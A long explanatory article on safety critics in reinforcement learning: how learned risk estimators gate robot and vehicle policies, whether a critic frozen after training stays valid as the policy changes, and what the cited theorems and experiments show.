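# Frozen Safety Critics and the Policies They Gate: Does a Risk Estimator Trained Once Stay Valid?

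## What is a safety critic, and how does it gate a learning policy?

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely it is that an action will lead to a failure. It is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Trial and error can break a robot or hurt someone, so engineers place the critic between the learning program and the machine to block actions with a high estimated risk. Often they train the critic beforehand and leave it unchanged while the program keeps learning. The critic is then used to rate behaviour that may differ more and more from its training data.

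In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at 0.3 metres per second, then gave it the harder task of walking at 0.4 without falling. At every time step the robot is in a state (its joint angles, tilt and speed) and takes an action, which is a set of motor commands. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Here it is a neural network that outputs probabilities over possible commands. The reward depends on the gap between the robot's speed and the target speed, with a small deduction for abrupt joint movements, and learning means adjusting the network to increase the total reward. Failure is a fall, which ends the attempt. The critic is learned from recorded falls because a fall is much easier to recognise afterwards than to predict with hand-written rules about tilt and foot placement.

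### Risk now and risk later

Checking the present state is not enough. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour: it has hit nothing yet, and no braking will save it. A robot halfway through a stumble may be in the same position. The critic therefore has to estimate what comes after an action, and Srinivasan and colleagues train it with a Bellman equation, a formula that expresses a long-run quantity through its own value one step later:

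Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is the action being considered, and Q(s, a) is that action's risk. I(s) is 1 if the robot has already fallen in state s and 0 otherwise. After a fall, the second term is zero and the risk is 1. Before a fall, the risk is that of the next state s′ and the next action a′, averaged (the E) over the ways the body and the ground might respond and the actions the policy might then choose. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives distant failures less weight.

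The discount, γ, determines how much a later failure adds to Q. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) point out in *Recovery RL* that Q is the probability of ever failing when γ is 1 and attempts end at the first failure. Srinivasan and colleagues use a γ of 0.7 and a risk limit of 0.1 by default. With these settings, a fall that is certain to come seven steps later scores 0.7 to the seventh power, about 0.08, which is below the limit. Later checks can still prevent the fall if a safe action remains by then.

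For each recorded transition, training computes the right-hand side with a slightly older copy of the network, then adjusts the current network to shrink the squared difference between the two sides. High risk estimates spread backwards from the fall to the moment before it, then to the moment before that. Some critics don't use the Bellman equation. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, label each recorded moment by whether a simulated quadruped stayed up for a fixed number of further steps, and train a classifier on the labels. A window of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and tended to block too much.

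The next action a′ in the equation has to come from some policy, so every such risk estimate depends on which policy is assumed to act afterwards. A policy-specific critic assumes one particular policy. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built one for a real quadruped in *Agile But Safe*. Their network estimates whether a fixed fast-running policy will reach its goal without a collision. A best-effort critic assumes the safest available policy. The critic in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) is of this type, and learns how far from failure a policy optimized only for safety can keep the system. If a careful policy could recover from a lunge forward but the running policy could not, the lunge can be dangerous by the policy-specific estimate and harmless by the best-effort one.

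### What happens to a risky proposal

The task policy learns to earn reward. The gate is a rule that compares the critic's estimate for each action the task policy proposes with a threshold, then passes, blocks or replaces the action. The resulting behaviour is the executed policy, which can differ a good deal from what the task policy proposed.

Gates differ mainly in what happens after they block an action. Srinivasan and colleagues sample a batch of actions from the task policy, discard those whose estimated risk is too high, and choose among the rest in proportion to their probabilities under the task policy. If no action passes, the robot takes the action with the lowest estimated risk. In their experiments, that action typically steadied the robot but left it little chance of further reward.

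Each time the任务 policy draws another action after a rejection, the gate has another chance to pass a dangerous one. Suppose the gate wrongly passes 5% of dangerous actions, and the policy keeps proposing until something passes. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, calculate that if the errors are independent, the chance that a dangerous action has passed is 40% after ten dangerous proposals and 92% after fifty. If the errors coincide perfectly, the chance stays at 5%. A neural network probably errs in similar ways on similar actions, so the chance for a learned critic likely lies between these extremes. A 5% error rate per action therefore does not guarantee a 5% error rate per decision.

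A gate can also hand control to a fallback policy trained only to avoid failure. In Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, the robot executes the task policy's action if its estimated risk is at or below the threshold, and the fallback policy's action otherwise. If the task policy learned only from the actions the robot carried out, it would never connect its blocked proposals with their outcomes and might keep repeating them. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record each outcome under the action the task policy proposed. Tairan He and colleagues use a handover gate on their quadruped, which runs at up to 3.1 metres per second. Their network estimates risk from the robot's state, without considering a proposed action. When the estimate is unsafe, a recovery policy takes over until it is safe again.

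The gentlest intervention moves the proposed action to the nearest one that the critic rates as safe. In general this means solving an optimisation problem at every time step. Ju and colleagues avoid that by treating the critic's output as a straight-line function of the action in the neighbourhood of the proposal, which gives the corrected action a* directly:

a* = a + g · max(0, c − g·a) / (‖g‖² + σ²/λ)

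The vector g points in the direction where predicted safety rises fastest, c is the level the action must reach along that direction, σ measures the disagreement among several critics trained side by side, and λ is a constant. A proposal that already reaches c stays unchanged. Because σ is in the denominator, the correction shrinks as the critics disagree more. This avoids large corrections based on an uncertain estimate, but it also relaxes the gate where the estimate is least certain. Ju and colleagues partly offset this by giving the more pessimistic critics extra weight in the safety estimate.

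The type of gate also affects the experience the task policy learns from. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) surveys gates that use mathematically verified checks, and its analysis also applies to learned gates. Moving each blocked action to the nearest safe one concentrates the corrected actions on the border of the permitted region, whereas replacing it with a random permitted action spreads them across the region. Concentrating actions at the border is risky with a learned critic, because a small estimation error there can make the gate pass an action it should block.

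The gate can make two kinds of error: a false pass, which lets a dangerous action through, and a false block, which stops a safe one. For the walking robot, a false pass can end in a fall. A false block may rule out the longer stride it needs to walk at 0.4 metres per second, and because the robot never takes that stride, it never records a success that could correct the estimate. Lowering the threshold reduces false passes but increases false blocks. In a simulated navigation task from Srinivasan and colleagues, the agent went straight between two lava pits with the threshold at 0.2 and took the long way round at 0.05.

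*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a task policy behind a perfect gate can learn with no information about safety, never fail during training, and still end up performing as well as the best safe policy. A perfect gate replaces every dangerous action with a safe one and leaves every safe action alone. The paper treats the gate as part of the environment, so a dangerous proposal has the effect of whatever action replaces it. The proof requires that the gate never pass a dangerous action or block a safe one, and a critic estimated from a finite set of falls may do either.

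### How the critic's estimate enters learning

The critic has the least influence on the policy when it only gates actions, as in Recovery RL. There, the task policy maximises reward alone, and the critic affects it only by determining which proposed actions reach the robot. If the critic wrongly passes an unsafe action that earns a high reward, training still reinforces that action, but the policy must first find it by chance.

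The critic's estimate can also enter the policy's objective as a penalty. Leaving out a term that encourages varied actions, the objective of Srinivasan and colleagues is to maximise the average of

r(s, a) + ν · (ε − Q(s, a))

where r is the reward, ε the risk threshold and ν a weight that rises during training while the estimated risk is above the threshold and falls while it is below. A lower estimate is now worth something in itself, whether or not the action is any safer. An underestimate pays off even for actions that the gate would have passed anyway.

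The most direct arrangement trains a policy by gradients through the critic. It calculates how small changes in the action would change the critic's output, and adjusts the policy accordingly. One version of Recovery RL trains its fallback policy this way to lower the critic's risk estimate. Ju and colleagues send gradients back through their correction formula, so that the task policy learns to propose actions that need little correcting. Outside robotics, *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) uses the method to push a language model's intermediate states towards higher predicted success, and refits the critic on fresh outputs as the model changes.

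Each arrangement makes the policy more likely than the last to exploit the critic's errors. A policy that learns by trial and error finds a mistaken estimate only when it happens to try an action the critic misjudges, while a gradient can lead the policy directly to such actions. A penalty can involve either kind of learning. If the learning algorithm subtracts the critic's estimate from the reward, it uses only the critic's values at actions the robot has tried. If it differentiates the penalty with respect to the action, the policy learns from gradients through the critic.

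### Why engineers freeze the critic

A frozen critic is one whose parameters no longer change while the task policy keeps learning. The most common reason for freezing a critic is the difficulty of collecting data, since it can only learn about failures from examples of them. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train it where failures are tolerable: in simulation, on a slow-moving robot, with a person standing by, or from records of past accidents. For their navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately steered the agent into the nearest obstacle from many starting points to collect examples of collisions before the task policy began. Updating the critic afterwards would require more failures of the current policy, which become scarce as the policy improves.

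Sometimes the labels exist only in simulation. He and colleagues trained their risk network entirely on simulated runs, where collisions do no damage and the simulator records them exactly, and then used it on a real quadruped. Training it further on the robot would have meant letting it run into walls and people.

The remaining motive is testing, and it comes from older engineering practice. Hobbs and colleagues describe guards that override the main controller of an aircraft or other vehicle. One such guard pulled an F-16 out of a dive in May 2016 after the pilot had lost consciousness. A guard like this is usually simpler to verify than the controller, and engineers do not have to verify it again when the controller changes, which is useful if the controller is a neural network that is updated every week. But these guards typically rely on a model of the vehicle's physics, and the argument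 is weaker when the guard is a learned critic. According to Wan and colleagues, engineers can skip the new verification only if, at each decision, none of the actions that the gate would allow are dangerous. The probability that at least one of them is dangerous is the probability that the worst possible policy gets a dangerous action through. Accuracy on the actions of last month's policy is a much easier requirement to meet, because it covers only the actions that policy chose.

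A frozen critic can go wrong in three ways. Its target may change, because the true risk of an action depends on the policy that acts afterwards, and that policy is still learning. It may also receive unfamiliar inputs. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* describes this mismatch, in which a critic trained on a cautious policy's data has to rate a task policy's bolder actions. Finally, the task policy may learn to exploit the critic's errors, since training reinforces actions that earn reward, including those the gate wrongly lets through.

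## Can a critic trained once stay correct while the policy changes?

A frozen critic's estimates never change, so it can stay correct only if the true risks don't change. The risks that a policy-specific critic estimates change whenever the policy does. A best-effort critic estimates risks that depend only on the dynamics (how the robot and its surroundings respond to each action) and on what counts as a failure, so the task policy can keep learning without changing them.

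### What each kind of critic estimates

The risk equation of Srinivasan and colleagues takes the next action a′ from a policy. Taking the lowest-risk action instead removes the policy from the equation and gives the best-effort risk, Q*:

Q*(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · E[ min over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

The average, E, now covers only chance events in the environment. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, study the case without chance events. In that case, Q* is 0 if some sequence of later actions avoids failure forever, and 1 otherwise.

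A label of 0 or 1 carries no information about how close the robot came to failing. Robotics researchers therefore often use a margin h(s), which is negative while the robot is safe and positive once it has failed. With margins, the best-effort critic obeys the reachability equation, which Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, write as

Q*(s, a) = max{ h(s), min over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) }

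The name comes from reachability analysis, the branch of control theory that studies which states a system can reach or avoid. Here Q* is the worst margin the robot will ever have if it takes action a and then the safest actions available. If Q* is positive, the robot will fail whatever it does next. If Q* is zero or negative, some sequence of actions can still avoid failure.

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) also presents the policy-specific version. This version takes the next action from the current policy instead of minimizing over actions. Any state that one particular policy can keep safe is a state that some policy can keep safe, so with exact estimates, a best-effort gate permits at least as much as a policy-specific one.

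A policy-specific critic can also have a fixed target if the policy it describes never changes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains critics for options, which are fixed skills such as driving to the next intersection on the left. A higher-level policy picks an option and follows it to the end, and the critic estimates the probability that the option will finish without a violation. That probability doesn't depend on the higher-level policy, which only affects how often each option comes up in each state, so engineers can pre-train the critic on data from any such policy. But the estimate doesn't cover what happens after the option ends, so an option that brings the car safely to a junction with no safe exit still gets a perfect score.

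The best-effort equations are hard to solve exactly, partly because it is hard to find the lowest-risk action when each action is a long list of motor commands. Zhang and colleagues train a second network to propose the action with the lowest estimated risk. If that network misses the safest action, the critic learns the higher risk of a less capable fallback policy. The gate may then block too many actions, but the critic's training target still doesn't depend on the task policy.

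The version with 0 and 1 also has a false solution. If the critic rates every action as certain to fail, the lowest risk at the next step is always 1, so the equation holds and the gate blocks every action. Castellano and colleagues prevent this by training on some states they already know are safe. Most researchers instead use a discount, which leaves a single solution but can change what that solution means. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) raises this objection against some recent methods.

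As in the risk equation, the discount can make a state look safe when failure is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues train their critic towards the value (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{h(s), Q(s′, a′)}. Suppose a car is sliding on ice towards an unavoidable collision, with a margin of −5 until the collision and +1 from then on. With a γ of 0.99, its score is 0.007 when the collision is 18 steps away but −0.04 when it is 19 steps away, so the critic rates the car as safe at 19 steps. This error doesn't depend on the policy, so it doesn't grow as the policy learns, and retraining with the same discount wouldn't remove it.

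### A braking example

Suppose a car can approach an obstacle and must then either brake or swerve late. Braking fails 1% of the time and a late swerve fails 50% of the time. There is no discount, so each figure is simply the probability of a crash. The old policy brakes after 98% of its approaches, which makes the risk of approaching

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.0198, or 1.98%.

Swerving saves time, and after more training the policy brakes only 40% of the time. The risk is now

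0.40 × 0.01 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.304, or 30.4%.

A policy-specific critic frozen under the old policy still estimates the risk of approaching at 1.98%. If the limit is 10%, the gate allows the approach, and with no further check almost a third of approaches end in a crash. A best-effort critic estimates the risk at 1% before and after the policy change, because the safest driver always brakes.

However, the gate also checks the next action. Even the frozen policy-specific critic rates the late swerve at 50% risk, so the gate blocks it and the car brakes, which brings the executed policy's risk back to 1%.

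| Risk of approaching | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| True risk without a gate | 1.98% | 30.4% |
| Frozen policy-specific estimate | 1.98% | 1.98% |
| Best-effort estimate | 1% | 1% |
| True risk with a gate that blocks the swerve | 1% | 1% |

When the policy changes, only the estimate for approaching becomes outdated, because it averages over what the policy will do next. The estimates for braking and swerving don't depend on any later choice.

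The gate makes up for the stale estimate only if the critic has learned how dangerous a late swerve is, and 1,000 approaches by the old policy contain only about 20 swerves. There must also still be time to brake when the gate blocks the swerve. If the policy has learned to approach too fast to brake in time, the gate can only choose between bad actions.

Even when a best-effort critic correctly estimates the risk of every action, the total risk can be too high. Suppose the policy squeezes past a parked lorry on each of ten laps, with a 9% chance of a crash each time, when it could have waited at no risk. The best-effort risk of each pass is 9%, because the estimate assumes the safest driving afterwards. That is below the 10% limit, so the gate allows all ten passes, and the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. A guarantee that covers a changing policy therefore requires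 either excluding small risks or tracking their total.

### Guarantees for a perfect gate

Oh and colleagues require the probability of failure to be exactly zero. Their safe set is the largest set of failure-free states in which some policy can keep the system forever with certainty. An action is safe if every state it might lead to is in this set.

A perfect gate changes only unsafe actions and keeps the system in the safe set, however the learning algorithm changes the task policy. An algorithm that reliably converges without the gate also converges with it. If the gate stays in place after training, a policy whose reward is slightly below the highest possible with the gate is at most that far below the best safe policy.

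Training starts inside the safe set, and every action the gate outputs leads only to states in that set, so the system remains there after any number of steps. This safety proof assumes nothing about the task policy, so the policy can change freely. The performance proof assumes that the gate allows all safe actions and no others. Finding the best proposal to send through the gate is then equivalent to finding the best safe action, so the highest achievable reward from any given state is the same in both problems.

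The theorem has strict conditions. The safe set must contain at least one state, and every training attempt must start inside it. The dynamics and the reward function must not change over time, and the rewards must be bounded. A perfect gate must exist and stay fixed. Oh and colleagues conclude that engineers need to compute the gate only once for any number of task policies, as long as the dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. Freezing the critic helps meet the requirement of a fixed gate, because a critic that keeps learning changes the gate, and with it the problem the task policy is learning to solve.

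The car in the braking example doesn't meet the conditions. Its brakes fail 1% of the time, so no action after an approach is certain to be safe, and a perfect gate would block the approach itself. If every moment on the road carried some risk of brake failure, the safe set would be empty and the theorem wouldn't apply.

A gate built on a neural network doesn't meet them either. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact method for computing the safe set becomes impractical beyond six continuous state dimensions. Their simulated cars had 40 or 72 sensor readings, so they trained a network to approximate the answer. A gate that relied only on the network's estimates let some violations through. A network fitted to finite data will place the border between safe and unsafe actions slightly wrong, and the discount can move it further.

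A false block may remove an action that the best safe policy needs, so the result about performance no longer holds. A false pass may take the system out of the safe set, where no policy is certain to avoid failure. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to a humanoid robot and state that it doesn't guarantee that their deployed controller is safe, because their learned gate only approximates a perfect one.

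### Guarantees that allow for errors

Other theorems allow a small risk and bound it. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, start from a fixed backup policy and a critic that estimates its risk. Their gate hands control to the backup policy when the proposed action is riskier than letting the backup policy act in the same state by more than a tolerance η. With an exact critic, the discounted probability of failure is at most the backup policy's own risk from the start plus η/(1 − γ), whatever the task policy proposes. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that the discount takes into account, so η/(1 − γ) adds up the extra risk that the gate allows at each step.

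Small errors in the critic can loosen the bound considerably. Wagener and colleagues show that if the critic's estimates are off by at most δ for every state and action, the bound rises by up to (1 + γ)δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 percentage points can add almost 20 percentage points to the bound.

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) proves a similar result for a best-effort critic. Its gate keeps a running budget of expected future cost and mixes in the safest action when the task policy's proposals would exceed it. If the car from the lorry example had a budget of 10%, the first pass would use nine percentage points, and the car would mostly have to wait on later laps. The expected discounted cost stays within the starting budget plus 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's largest error.

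Both results hold for any task policy, so they can apply to a frozen critic as well as to one that is still learning. But they depend on the critic's largest error over all states and actions. Testing the critic on recorded data can't establish how large that error is, because it may occur on an action missing from the data.

One way to avoid errors in the critic is to calculate the gate from known dynamics. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for systems with a finite number of states and gives a strict guarantee throughout learning, even with a risk limit above zero. When the dynamics are unknown, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate them while the agent explores and calculate the gate from those estimates. They also have to decide when to recalculate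 it. The true best-effort risks stay the same, but the estimates can still improve, so a fixed target alone doesn't justify freezing the critic.

### The guarantee for the walking robot's critic

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy during fine-tuning, the phase after pre-training in which the robot learns the faster walk, keeps its discounted risk of failure within the limit ε, under four assumptions:

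- The critic is exact for every state and action that the robot experiences.
- The pre-training data cover all the states and actions that come up during fine-tuning.
- If an action can lead directly to a failure, it does so with a probability above ε.
- In every safe state, at least one action has some chance of leading to another safe state.

They make these assumptions only for the proof and say their experiments don't rely on them. The requirement for an exact critic and full coverage is the hardest to meet. A network trained on a limited number of falls won't be exact, and a robot that learns to walk faster is likely to enter states it never reached at the slower speed.

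The proof is by contradiction. If the risk of the executed policy reached ε, the robot would at some point have to take an action that can lead directly to a fall. By assumption, the probability of that fall is above ε, so an exact critic would rate the action above ε and the gate would block it.

This argument uses only the chance of falling at the next step. Like the 50% risk of the late swerve, that chance is the same for every policy, so a critic trained under one policy can protect another. But the argument works only because the assumptions exclude small risks. With a limit of 10%, a car whose brakes fail 1% of the time violates those assumptions, and so does the car that squeezes past the lorry.

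The proof also has a gap because it doesn't fully account for the discount. With the default γ of 0.7 and limit ε of 0.1, an action with a 12% chance of an immediate fall satisfies the assumption about small risks, but its score is 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084, so the gate passes it. If the old policy was always careful after such an action, the frozen critic keeps scoring it at 0.084. A new policy that takes two such actions in a row has a discounted risk of about 0.136, which is above the limit. To close the gap, the assumption would have to require a probability above ε/γ, or about 14%.

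The assumption about safe states is also too weak. A late swerve has a 50% chance of ending safely, so it satisfies the assumption, but the gate blocks it. The proof needs at least one action that the gate will pass, a condition Srinivasan and colleagues add at the end.

The theory and the fine-tuning algorithm also use different critics. A corollary states that all the policies in fine-tuning are safe, but its proof gates each policy with a critic computed for that same policy. The algorithm, as printed, starts from the pre-trained critic. It updates the policy and the weights on safety and on varied actions, but it has no line that updates the critic, although the pre-training algorithm has one. In their discussion of earlier research, Srinivasan and colleagues describe a safety layer that can adapt in parallel with the policy, which fits the corollary better than the algorithm. The corollary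 therefore doesn't cover the algorithm's frozen critic. The main theorem's argument could still cover it, but only if the corrected assumption about small risks holds.

The training procedure also departs from the theory, in which the critic estimates the risk of the executed policy, with the gate in place. Srinivasan and colleagues instead draw the next action in the Bellman equation from the task policy without the gate, because early in training the critic was so pessimistic that it rejected most safe actions. In the braking example, a critic trained this way on the new policy would estimate the risk of approaching at 30.4% and block every approach, although the risk with the gate in place is 1%.

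## How reliable is the critic on states and actions it was not trained on?

Training corrects a critic's outputs only at the states and actions in its data. Elsewhere, the outputs depend on how the network generalises. Suppose the walking robot's records stop at 0.3 metres per second, and the robot fell in 2% of attempts at every recorded speed. One network might output a risk of 2% at all speeds. Another might output 2% up to 0.3 and 60% at 0.4. Both fit the records equally well, so training error cannot be used to choose between them at 0.4.

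A dataset's coverage is how well it includes the inputs that the critic later has to rate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, used the term "extrapolation error" for the mistakes that follow from poor coverage, and warned that without enough data nearby, an estimate "may be arbitrarily bad". A best-effort critic has this problem as much as a policy-specific one. Its target doesn't change with the policy, but its estimate for an unrecorded action is still a guess. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid the problem in their safety proof by assuming full coverage.

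### New actions and new states

A policy improves by taking rewarding actions more often, including some that the old policy almost never took. Suppose the old policy took a long stride once in every 10,000 visits to some state, and the critic's training data contains 1,000 visits to that state. There is a 90% chance that the data includes no long strides from there. If long strides earn more reward, the new policy may take one on every third visit. The critic then has to rate an action it has no data on, even though the state itself is common in its data.

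New actions lead to new states. For example, long strides tip the robot further forward than it ever leaned at the slower speed. In that posture, even a familiar motor command forms a state-action pair that the critic was not trained on.

When only the action is new, the gate can fall back on another action that the records cover in the same state, such as the old short stride. When the state is new, the records cover none of the available actions, so any substitute the gate picks is also a guess.

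A critic that takes no action as input avoids the problem of unfamiliar actions. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) train a safety value on states alone, using judgements about which of two short clips is safer. It can score a trajectory from any policy, whereas a score for a state-action pair is meaningful only for actions like those of the policy that collected the data. But a new policy may still reach states that appear in none of the clips.

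Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, tested a learned failure detector on a policy it was not trained on. The detector uses camera images and planned actions to estimate whether a robot arm will fail at a task. After training on attempts by π0.5, a large model that turns images and instructions into movements, it scored 0.94 on attempts by a different policy called ACT, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When trained on ACT and tested on π0.5, it scored 0.56. This suggests that a detector can stay accurate on a new policy if the old policy's behaviour covers the new one's. A policy that is still learning tends to move from a narrower range of behaviour to behaviour missing from the detector's training data, which is the unfavourable case.

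### Guesses that enter during training

Poor coverage can also make the critic's estimates less accurate for actions that are in the data. The Bellman target uses the critic's own estimate for the next action, which is a guess if the data doesn't contain that action. Training then carries any error in that guess into the estimate for the recorded action, and from there into the estimates for earlier actions.

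Choosing the lowest of several risk estimates tends to understate the risk. Suppose ten unrecorded actions each carry a true risk of 30%, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 15% on average. A best-effort critic uses that minimum as its training target, so it learns about half the true risk even though the individual estimates are correct on average.

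Fujimoto and colleagues used a simulated one-legged robot to measure how much such errors harm ordinary reward critics. One agent acted and learned for a million steps. A second ran the same algorithm on the same data without acting and performed worse in every trial. A third learned from an expert's records. It soon switched to actions the expert never took, because its critic overrated them, and its value estimates diverged.

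The agent that acted could correct its critic's overestimates by trying the overrated actions and recording the disappointing results. A frozen critic can't be corrected this way, even if the robot takes the action. Collecting fresh data doesn't fully solve the problem either. *For SALE* (2023) reports extrapolation error in agents that gathered their own data, after a design change expanded the network's action-dependent input, from 8 numbers to 256 for one simulated robot.

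Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, keep unrecorded actions out of the training target altogether. Their critic rates states, with higher scores for safer ones, and its target uses only the next state that actually followed in the records. Fitting the average of those targets would estimate how safe the state is under the policy that collected the data. To get closer to the best-effort value, they use expectile regression, which weights errors unevenly:

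loss = |τ − 1(y < 0)| · y²

Here y is the target minus the estimate, and 1(y < 0) is 1 when the estimate is too high and 0 otherwise. With τ at 0.5, errors in both directions count equally. With τ at 0.9, an estimate that is too low counts nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the fit moves towards the best outcomes in the data.

Suppose that in some state a fifth of the recorded drivers braked and reached a next state with a safety score of 1, while the rest carried on and reached one with a score of 0. The fitted score is then 0.20 with τ at 0.5, 0.69 at 0.9 and 0.96 at 0.99. With τ at 0.99, the critic nearly recovers the value of braking without rating any action missing from the records.

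However, the method can't tell whether a good outcome came from a good action or from luck. If every driver did the same thing on ice and a fifth of them escaped by luck, the fitted scores would be the same as if that fifth had escaped by choosing a better action. With τ at 0.99, the critic would rate a state with an 80% failure rate as almost perfectly safe. Tayal and colleagues found signs of this. On a simulated car with predictable dynamics, raising τ from 0.5 to 0.99 increased the share of safe episodes from 96.5% to 98.3%. On a hopping robot with less predictable data, there were no violations with τ up to 0.9, but at 0.99 there were some, and the reward fell from 770 to 527.

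They also trained a version of the car's critic through a learned model of the dynamics, which can predict the results of actions that aren't in the data. With this version, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 1.7% to 5.4%. Tayal and colleagues attribute the increase to those actions, but the car's data came from steering commands drawn at random from the whole permitted range, so the data can't have missed many. Errors in the learned model may explain much of the increase. Such broad data also make this an easier test for any critic than records from a single careful policy would.

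Their gate still has to evaluate new actions once the robot is running. It uses a learned model in which an action's effect is proportional to its size. If a larger command has a disproportionate effect, such as a skid, the model's prediction will be wrong however well the critic rates states.

### A critic trained on a cautious policy

The usual way of training a best-effort critic creates its own coverage problem, because the critic learns alongside a fallback policy and its data come from that policy's attempts to stay safe. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura and colleagues study a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A policy trained only to avoid spills may never grasp the bag, in which case its data cover dragging and lifting poorly, even though the gate has to evaluate those actions.

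The robot sees the bag through cameras, so the critic works with a world model, a network that compresses the images into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers change after each action. Nakamura and colleagues train the critic half on predicted trajectories of the fallback policy and half on those of the task policy, so it gets examples of both cautious and task-directed behaviour.

Nakamura and colleagues also change the margin, which measures how far a state is from failure. People label each image only as a failure or not, so a margin trained as a classifier jumps at the border between the two. The critic then gives similar scores to nearly all actions until failure is close. To prevent this, the researchers add a penalty that keeps the margin's slope small between safe and failed examples, so the scores change gradually and the gate can distinguish a slightly riskier action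 from a slightly safer one.

Their gate for the arm samples 7,600 candidate actions, discards those that score too low, and executes the remaining one closest to the task policy's proposal. Many candidates are blends of the task policy's action and the fallback policy's action, which neither policy would have chosen. The gate needs accurate estimates over a wide range of actions, and one falsely high score near the proposal is enough to cause a false pass.

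The simulation tested only the effect of the smooth margin. Without a gate, a car steering by camera images avoided two obstacles in 41% of 100 runs. Gates raised this to 97% with the ordinary margin and 100% with the smooth margin. Nakamura and colleagues report that adjusting the car's actions required smaller corrections than switching to the fallback policy, by 45% with the smooth margin and 13% with the ordinary one. Part of that difference arises because switching required larger corrections with the smooth margin than with the ordinary one. The average corrections from the adjusting gates differed less, at 1.1 and 1.3.

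The test of mixed data ran a fixed diagonal lift on the real arm, which always spilled the sweets without a gate. With the mixed-data critic, the gate removed the dangerous part of the movement, and the arm slid the bag along the table. With a critic that had the same smooth margin but was trained without task-policy data, the gate allowed erratic movements, and the arm spilled the sweets in 20% of trials. The published plots show ten lifts per method, so 20% may mean only two spills.

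The best-known result of the study came from a further test, in which a learned task policy controlled the arm. Nakamura and colleagues ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions:

| Gate | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the fallback policy, smooth margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Adjust the action, ordinary margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
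| Adjust the action, smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The rise from 38% to 80% needed both the smooth margin and a gate that adjusts actions. It doesn't measure the benefit of mixed data, because every critic in this test was trained with the task policy's data. The evidence for the effect of coverage is the 20% spill rate on the fixed lift.

The gate also moved the arm into situations unfamiliar to the task policy. From the starting position where the policy sometimes chose a safe grasp and sometimes a dangerous one, 60% of trials stalled. In some of them, the gate had prevented a spill but left the arm where the policy couldn't finish the lift. The executed policy can therefore reach states that neither the task policy nor the fallback policy would reach alone, so mixing their separate trajectories doesn't cover those states.

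The task policy stayed fixed while the critic trained, so the experiment tests a mismatch between two known policies. If the task policy had kept learning, its half of the data would have gone out of date. The mixture may also bring back a problem with policy-specific critics, which is that their training target changes whenever the policy does. This is because Nakamura and colleagues describe taking the current and next actions of each stored transition from the same policy, which is the task policy in half of the data.

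World models add another source of error, since their predictions can also be wrong outside their training data. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes models that predict harmless outcomes for unsafe actions, which makes the critic overconfident and the gate intervene too late. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a world model predicts that the robot will jump from a failure region to a safe place. Nakamura and colleagues limit these errors by training on predictions only eight steps long, because longer ones become unreliable.

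### Should the critic take the action as an input?

A critic that rates only states cannot compare proposed actions on its own. Ju and colleagues built a state-only critic and a state-action critic for their simulated quadruped. The state-only version uses the simulator's standard physics to predict the next state, then rates that state. The state-action version takes the proposed action as an input and learns its effect from recorded outcomes. They trained both on flat ground with randomly varied physics, then tested them with stronger pushes, uneven ground and noisy actions.

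When pushed, the robot stayed up more often with the state-action critic than with the state-only critic, which relied on a physics model that didn't account for the disturbances. In one run on uneven ground, the state-only critic's safety score for the predicted next state fell to about 0.5, while its score for the state the robot actually reached stayed near 1. As a result, the gate made corrections that the robot didn't need. If the error had gone the other way, the gate would have missed a real danger.

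Under frequent action noise with a standard deviation of half the action range, the state-only version did better. Ju and colleagues attribute this to the state-action critic's direct dependence on the action. They publish the comparison as curves averaged over five training runs, without a table of success rates.

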